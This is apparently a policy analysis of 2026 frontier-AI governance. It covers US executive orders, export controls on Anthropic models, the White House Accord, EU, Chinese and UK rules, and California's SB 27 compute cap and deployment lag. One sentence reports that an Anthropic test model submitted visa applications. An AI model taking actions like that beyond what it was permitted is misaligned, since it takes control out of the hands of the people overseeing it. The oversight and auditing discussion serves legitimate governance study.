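Trump had planned to sign a broader executive order on May 21 but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The Washington Times (2026) describes the earlier draft as a plan, presented as voluntary, for the government to prescreen AI products. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, kept a voluntary period of early access and barred interpreting the order as a licensing requirement.

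Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", based on a classified benchmark of its hacking abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not qualify. The 30 days of early access to a covered model come before a limited preview, not just before general release, and the developer can work with officials to choose the partners who take part. A developer may also ask officials about a model it is still developing, so they could become involved during training at the company's request.

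The licensing disclaimer gives developers little protection because it covers only one section of the order, and the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. If officials demanded permission under a different law, a developer couldn't use the disclaimer to stop them.

### Two models withdrawn and one held back

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used a different law, applying export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The public lost access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its general release. Export controls can require a company to get a licence before sending technology abroad, and sometimes before sharing it with foreigners inside the United States. An online service with customers worldwide can't easily meet such a condition. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before making them available,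 according to Fortune (2026).

Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities. At their request, it began on June 26 with a small group of partners, whose participation it disclosed to the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. On July 8, according to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI its approval.

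The broad launch was cleared after 12 days. If a developer used the full 30 days of early access under the June order and then held a 12-day preview, it would release the model to everyone six weeks after giving it to officials. Neither intervention stopped Anthropic or OpenAI from training their next models.

### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. In early August the administration reviewed the finished document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but refused to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the refusal "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

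Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, not early checkpoints (Fortune, 2026). Officials from several parts of the administration would run the review, with no single agency in charge. Testing a nearly finished model gives more useful results, but by then the developer's staff may have used it for months.

The framework also appears to leave out models with published weights, for which a check before release matters most. A practical reason is that Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish some of the most important open models and have little reason to join a voluntary American scheme. But the exclusion would also cover American open models, and it could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

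In September a coalition asked the administration to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs to see it while members are writing their own rules. This is a good argument even for supporters of the framework, because Congress can't put a successful procedure into law without knowing what it is.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

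OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here just means AI. Trump ordered the government that same day to use the new term, and CAISI later became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The Accord is one page long and calls for four layers of protection: technical controls, internal monitoring, outside auditors and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its message to the companies as "police yourselves", though the Accord leaves room for future laws. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

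The companies had no deadlines until December 3, when they agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Set up an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
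| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of directors check whether the company is keeping its promises |

The auditors may start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check are in place. The list sets no deadline for them to finish and includes no commitment to publish their findings. The Accord doesn't create an evaluation gate either, because a company could receive a bad audit and release its model the next day. Still, an auditor with good access could learn about internal models that no government test covers, and dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word.

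The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Members discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, but they agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers.

### A testing centre closer to the White House

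Meanwhile, the White House gained more influence over CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, whom the Commerce Secretary had already invited to help manage CAISI. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

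CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. Chris Fall, its director in May, had replaced a former Anthropic employee who was pushed out after four days, according to Axios. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Closer ties could speed up decisions, since several agencies share responsibility under the June order. Those ties also make it harder for CAISI to report a result the president's advisers don't want to hear. If CAISI no longer publishes its findings, outsiders can't tell whether officials followed the evidence when they held back a model or let it through.

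### Is this licensing without a statute?

The Center for American Progress argues that these events amount to a licensing system. In its view, the administration has decided, without explicit authority from Congress, what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use them. The think tank made this argument before the Accord, so its evidence comes mainly from June, July and August.

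The GPT-5.6 launch fits the description well. OpenAI waited for officials to agree to a broad launch, though no law required it to. Their request was hard to refuse because they had shown what could happen otherwise two weeks earlier, when Anthropic's models disappeared.

The phrase "without a statute" is imprecise. Officials did have a statute for controlling exports, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, although Congress didn't write it to decide whether Americans could use a chatbot. The Commerce Department administers export controls under the Act, which exempts many of its decisions from the usual rules on agency procedure and court review. For GPT-5.6, officials relied only on a request. The Center for American Progress also calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the June order. They contradict the order's spirit but probably not its wording, because the disclaimer covers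 only one section.

It is less clear that the government has created an approval system. The two episodes, which happened within four weeks, show that officials can stop a release, but they don't show that every developer must ask first. Under a normal licensing system, a company would know which models needed approval, how to apply and what standard to meet. The Accord is a further reason to doubt that a permanent system exists, because it relies on companies to monitor themselves. A more accurate description is occasional approval without public rules. This may be worse for developers than a formal licence, because they can't predict when officials will step in.

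The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to override the decision. The center therefore objects mainly to how the administration used its power, and its proposals would leave training unlicensed even if Congress adopted them in full.

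### The case for acting informally

The administration denies that it is regulating models. After Trump signed the June order, the White House posted that it was not conducting AI model oversight, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, at the launch of the Accord, praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) read the order's disclaimer as support for this voluntary approach.

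The best argument for informal action is speed. Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials in April, and eight months later Congress still hadn't passed a law on frontier models. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5's release. A preview like GPT-5.6's can also give trusted companies time to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before criminals get the same model. Officials can lift a request as soon as a problem is fixed, while a formal rule may stay in force after people recognise it as a mistake.

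Informal action also avoids putting the wrong standard into law, which Amodei worried would happen if detailed rules were written too early. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials can deal with each one directly.

These are good reasons to act quickly in an emergency, but much weaker reasons to keep the procedure secret afterward. By August the administration had written a framework and explained it to companies, so it could have published at least the deadlines, the kinds of risk it would consider and how to challenge a decision.

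### The European Union

The EU has the most developed legal duties that apply during training. Its AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers in August 2026, and developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A developer planning a very large model would go through these steps:

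1. It estimates the training compute. Within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the EU's threshold, it notifies the Commission.
2. If it follows the code of practice, it confirms a safety framework within four weeks of that notice.
3. It assesses risks while the model is in development, with lighter evaluations at set points. The developer might choose those points by time, training compute or stage of development.
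4. Before release, it completes a fuller assessment and prepares a report on the model for the Commission's AI Office.
5. After release, it keeps assessing the model, protects it against theft and reports serious incidents.

The developer never needs the Commission's approval to continue, so a dangerous model could reach the market before an official had read the report. But the Act allows the Commission to demand information afterwards, conduct its own evaluation of the model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

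The code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still comply with the Act, though they can show their compliance in other ways. An American company that ignored the Accord would face embarrassment but no fine.

By December 2026 the Commission had held its power to fine for only four months, too short a time to judge how firmly it will use that power. The early notice is still useful because officials learn that a large model is coming and can ask about its security and prepare to examine it, without having to guess whether it should be allowed.

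### China

China has something much closer to an approval gate, but it applies before a service launches to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in effect since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The filing works much like a permit for a public chatbot, because the company normally waits for regulators to accept it before a full launch.

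In an early example, Baidu introduced Ernie Bot in March 2023 but limited who could use it, then opened it to the general public on August 31 after getting approval. The rules were new, so that wait of more than five months is weak evidence of how long a filing takes now. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the national filing.

The Chinese tests measure different things from the American and British ones. Guidance published in 2024, which became the basis of a national standard in 2025, told companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including political content, discrimination and violations of privacy. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. A 10 percent failure rate may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but it would be a very poor standard for instructions on making a weapon.

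The measures exempt most research because they do not apply to companies, universities and other institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company could therefore train a frontier model and use it for its own research without filing it under these measures. Once the company offers a public service, the measures also require that the model's training data came from lawful sources. The Chinese government thus regulates part of training, but checks most of this work afterwards.

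### The United Kingdom

Britain has the lightest system of the four. The AI Security Institute can test a model only if the developer agrees, and no law lets it demand access, delay a launch or fine a company that refuses. The government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but testing is still voluntary.

This arrangement has produced some of the most informative public evidence about frontier models, including the hacking tests that compared GPT-5.6 Sol with both Astra models. Developers may be more willing to switch off a model's safeguards for researchers who can't use the results to block the model. But a company with something to hide can refuse the tests. When the institute paused its riskiest tests in August 2026, no developer had a legal duty to wait for them to resume.

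| System | Before or during training | Before internal use | Before public release | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | No general duty | No general duty; CAISI tests some unreleased models | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Commerce Department, through export controls |
| EU | Notice of very large models; risk assessment | Risk duties continue, but the line between research and use is unclear | Assessment and report, without approval | European Commission, mainly after release |
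| China | Training-data rules for public services | Exempt if the model isn't offered to the public | Security assessment and filing for many services | Regulators, before or after launch |
| United Kingdom | No general duty | No general duty | Testing by agreement | No special power over frontier models |

### Delay and secrecy

Government checks have not always caused long delays. OpenAI waited 12 days for approval, less time than METR spent actively testing GPT-5. But on June 26 the company couldn't know whether it would wait 12 days or 12 weeks. A fixed 30-day deadline might have been easier to plan for, even though it would have been longer. The EU avoids this problem by letting the release go ahead, but the model may have to be withdrawn when people already rely on it.

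Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking benchmark, developers could train models to do well or badly on it, and attackers might learn which weaknesses interested officials. These reasons don't apply to the rules for choosing models, setting deadlines and hearing objections. China publishes its measures and lists of the services that have completed a filing, and the EU publishes its law, guidelines and code. Strangely, the public can't read the American framework, the only one that its government describes as a voluntary partnership.

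### Unequal treatment and compliance

In June the government imposed a legal restriction on Anthropic but made only a request of OpenAI. Timing may explain the difference, since Fable 5 was already public, while officials could still ask OpenAI to change its plans before GPT-5.6 launched. But the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. The Center for American Progress fears political favouritism, and imagines officials choosing one party as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other. Nothing about the June decisions proves a political motive, but without published standards, a company would have little chance of showing that it had been treated worse.

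The Accord has a similar coverage problem. Microsoft has a CAISI testing agreement but isn't among the six signatories, nor is any Chinese developer. A law could apply the same duty to every company above a threshold, while a voluntary pledge covers only those that choose to join or feel they can't refuse.

The record on compliance is mixed. OpenAI followed the government's request, and the six Accord companies agreed to dates within about two months of signing. But officials have struggled to get prompt information about incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's first action followed a case in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders then warned all AI companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated".

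They had no new law to back up that warning. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the task force's vice chairs, is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks early. It could give officials much better information, especially about models that only a company's staff can use. A company would still have to notice the incident, and reporting it would be voluntary unless another law already required it.

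## Limits on the pace of development without a training licence

A government can slow AI development without approving each training run, by limiting how much computing power a company uses for research or how soon the company may use a new model to do that research. California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would do both. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on December 7, 2026 with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

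The bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the launch, said companies largely neglect basic safety practices because none will risk falling behind. A limit on all the leading companies would ease some of the pressure to keep up.

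### What SB 27 would require

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe two limits that would start on April 1, 2027:

- A compute cap: a covered developer could use no more than a set percentage of its compute for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents.
- A deployment lag: for a set period after a frontier model's weights last changed, the developer could train the model, evaluate it, offer it to customers, or run it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs or trains frontier models.

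The bill covers a developer that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay. The lag applies only to models above the same compute threshold, which is a tenth of the figure in California's existing law. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest but didn't name them.

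The text leaves the percentage and the number of days blank. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. From July 2027, it could also restrict the pace of progress in other ways or set a minimum amount of compute for safety. Developers would publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities, how they divide their compute, and how much their staff think AI speeds up their work.

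Other California senators want to go further than SB 27, which would let work on self-improving AI continue more slowly. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package, introduced the same day as SB 27, that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

### The compute cap at 20 percent

Suppose the state sets the cap at 20 percent, and a developer has 500,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed. In a 30-day month they perform:

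500,000 × (4.95 × 10^14) × (2.59 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 64 percent of its compute for research into new capabilities. If this developer did the same, it would use about 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP a month for such research. The cap would reduce this to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The developer could still start a training run of 10^26 FLOP at any time. If it used its whole research budget, the run would take about 23 days, compared with 7 before the cap. That would leave no compute for other capabilities research during the run, so the developer would probably stretch it over several months or train a smaller model.

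A percentage cap only loosely limits a growing company. If the developer bought another 500,000 chips, its research allowance would double. Better algorithms would also let it do more with each operation. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, they would make up for the cut from 64 to 20 percent in about eight months. It would probably take longer, because the cap would also slow algorithm research. Officials could use the quarterly reviews to tighten the cap, if they were willing to keep doing so.

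### The deployment lag at 60 days

Suppose the lag is 60 days and the developer finishes a model on May 1. The developer can sell access to the model that day but can't use it for frontier research until June 30. If it adjusts the weights on June 10, it can't use the new version for that research until August 9, though it could presumably use a saved copy of the May 1 version from June 30.

The lag in SB 27 is meant to stop each new model from immediately speeding up work on the next one. It is a narrower rule than the fixed wait before internal use that annawang proposed, during which only safety testing would be allowed. Under SB 27, a company could earn money from a model throughout the lag, and nobody would have to test the model before the lag ended.

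Lifland and colleagues support the bill, but their main objection is that a company could avoid the lag by doing its research with models below 10^25 FLOP. They think algorithms are improving so quickly that a new model of that size could beat the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. At a sixfold yearly improvement, this loophole would be fairly small:

6^(90/365) ≈ 1.6

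After 90 days, a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would only match an older one trained with 1.6 × 10^25. The loophole would be much bigger if progress were faster, as OpenAI's data on pretraining suggest it may be, or if the company could distil its newest large model into a small one. Removing the exemption would close the loophole, but the lag would then apply to many models that are no use for automating research.

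### The SAFE AI Act's growth limits

The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, according to Hashim and colleagues. CAISI could set limits on either the capabilities themselves or the inputs to development, such as compute. The draft would also require human oversight.

Inputs are easier to count, but a limit on them can still allow very fast progress. Suppose CAISI let a company's research compute grow by 50 percent a year, and algorithms became six times as efficient each year. The company could then do the equivalent of nine times as much training each year as the year before.

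A limit on capabilities would account for better algorithms, but officials would need a measure that companies couldn't manipulate. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested common limits, based partly on perplexity, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but prefer other methods. They point out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text poorly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was.

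Human oversight also needs a definition. An engineer who approves 500 AI-written changes a day formally oversees the work but probably doesn't understand most of it. A stricter rule could require a named person to be able to explain every important change to how a model is trained. That would also slow research, perhaps more than a cap would, because people read far more slowly than AI agents write.

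### Amodei's speed limit and Anthropic's delays

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for AI companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. The sequel, published on November 30, outlines a law built on five principles. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would set a speed limit to stop AI from reaching full recursive self-improvement, and would also slow frontier progress more generally. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable".

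Amodei uses "full recursive self-improvement" to mean a model building its successor, which then builds its own, without human intervention or understanding. AI can't do this yet, but he thinks it may soon be able to. The speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help improve future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait.

Some of the proposals concern training directly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes a proposal to require companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model. Under this proposal, the government could block internal training or use, as well as public release, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. In June, Amodei had asked only for a power to block or reverse releases.

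As a first step, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

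Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on the capabilities of future models. This is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei recommends for everyone. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the promise hopelessly inadequate. If the critical stage of self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude, as Häggström supposes, the waits would add at most 84 days.

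Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment and may lengthen it. Even a short trial could show whether staff can separate capabilities research from their other work, which they would have to do if the rule became law in any form.

### How much time the delays buy

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which simulates how research speeds up as AI does more of it. The results vary widely with the assumptions, and Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of this particular delay.

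The effect is small because the company continues its research while the training run waits. A much simpler calculation shows how this works. If a new model is D days late, the research time lost is roughly:

D × (1 − old research speed / new research speed)

If the new model would make research 6 percent faster than the old one does, a 42-day delay sets research back by 42 × (1 − 1/1.06), or about 2.4 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same delay sets it back by 21 days.

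A wait that applies to every new model has a larger effect, because researchers always have to work with older tools. The table gives the project's estimates.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
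| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same milestones |
| 15 percent compute cap from January 2027 | About a year until an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself |

The figures for the waits assume that companies follow the rule throughout the period of fast progress. The 60- to 90-day estimate also assumes, generously, that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. The cap has a much larger effect because it slows all capabilities research, including work people do without a new model's help.

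These forecasts come from people who want AI development to slow down, and some of them have advised one of SB 27's sponsors. They also expect AI to automate its own research soon, probably in 2027. If that took until the 2030s, a wait would matter less for now because AI would be contributing less to the research.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That can be true even if Lifland is right, since six weeks could lose Anthropic its place in the race while hardly changing when someone builds a dangerous model. Lifland's estimate also leaves out the value of better security, which was the main reason for the delay.

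### Can anyone check?

To enforce a compute cap, an auditor has to know what all of a company's chips are doing. A training licence is easier to enforce, at least at first, because a very large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. But if the licence limited the run's data or methods, inspectors would need much closer access too.

SB 27 would only weakly limit the pace of development. Lifland and colleagues report that independent verification of the monthly reports would begin only on October 1, 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit a company. The bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them, so a developer could manipulate its count.

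Suppose a developer has equal numbers of old and new chips. The new chips have three times the official speed of the old ones but do only twice as much useful research. If the developer uses the old chips for research and the new ones for customers, it can report a research share of one quarter, even though the share measured by useful work is one third. This would be less of a problem if every company used the same formula, though officials would have to update it for each new chip.

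Inspectors would need different evidence to check compliance with the deployment lag. They would look at records of which model each employee used, for what task, and whether the result went into the company's training software. They would also have to decide which improvements were "material".

Embedded evaluators could help with both rules. Another California bill, AB 1, would add them to the state's existing law (Mowshowitz 2026, *RTFB*). Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a lighter measure that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Disclosure alone wouldn't slow any company, but officials need that information before they can choose a sensible cap.

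Outsiders can't confirm that a developer has voluntarily delayed training. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and moved on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a false pause. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could confirm whether a pause was real if the company let them publish what they found.

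Even a proven violation might cost a large company little. SB 27's fines could reach $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for each day of a violation, but the bill leaves that percentage blank as well. If only the fixed amount applied, a company with $50 billion in revenue that broke the cap every day for a year would pay at most $365 million, or 0.7 percent of its revenue.

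### Would the work move elsewhere?

Some AI research could move to smaller companies. A startup that spends less than $1 billion could use a frontier developer's newest model for AI research from the day it went on sale, and that work wouldn't count toward the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues worry that the developer would then obtain the results, perhaps through a contract or a takeover. The bill could count research that a developer pays for or later buys, but it would be much harder to stop the developer from reading a startup's published paper.

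A training licence would be better at limiting a startup that wanted to train a large model itself, since it would cover anyone above the compute threshold, but no better at limiting one that ran thousands of small experiments.

Work could also move abroad, or foreign rivals could catch up. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept their present speed, a one-year American slowdown could erase that lead. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced research to steal. This is plausible while Chinese companies depend on American work, but the effect would fade as they caught up.

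According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland doubts that a domestic slowdown would be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years. Supporters of an international compute limit make the same argument, and an American training licence would have the same weakness. A cap is somewhat easier to adapt than a licence, since officials could loosen it in one quarterly review if a foreign rival got close.

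### Would safety research slow down too?

A well-designed cap could increase safety research, because the company would have to use the freed computing power for something else. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of total computing power. Other research, including safety, and the filters that screen for misuse each rise from 4 to 11 percent. Most of the rest goes to customers, whose share grows from 19 to 51 percent.

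No cap guarantees that division. A company could give all the freed chips to customers and spend the extra revenue on more chips, which would raise its research allowance. California's power to set a minimum for safety could help, but a company could meet the minimum by relabelling its ordinary research as safety research. Work on making a model follow instructions better, for instance, improves both its safety and its commercial value.

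Officials could also make the opposite mistake and count every training experiment toward the cap. Safety researchers who need to train models, perhaps to see how deception develops, would then compete with product teams for a smaller allowance, and would probably lose.

A training licence would delay safety researchers who needed a large new model, but it would not affect their smaller experiments. The deployment lag hinders these researchers less, since they could use a new model for safety work immediately.

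### When a limit becomes a licence

Under a 20 percent cap, a developer can check its own records against the rule and start training without asking anyone, which it could not do under a licence. This difference shrinks as the percentage falls. At 1 percent, the developer with 500,000 chips would need almost 16 months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. If the state could grant exceptions to a cap that strict, any company that wanted to train a frontier model would have to apply for one.

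A limit on capabilities, whatever its level, could lead to officials judging forecasts of what a model will be able to do, as they would under a training licence. Mowshowitz thinks SB 27 might allow the state to set absolute limits on how far capabilities advance. A developer can't be sure before a run how capable the model will be, so it would want an official's assurance beforehand that it could use the model it had paid to train. A rule that let the developer finish the run but keep the model locked away would avoid the need for forecasts, though someone might steal the weights.

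Amodei's proposal to let the government block training comes closest to licensing. A company would assess the risk and could then begin training unless officials stopped it. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects disputes over how to use it, because the science of risk assessment is still poor. If the law also made companies wait 30 days after submitting their assessment, the procedure would resemble the one for a first human drug trial in the United States, which may begin if the regulator does not object within that time.
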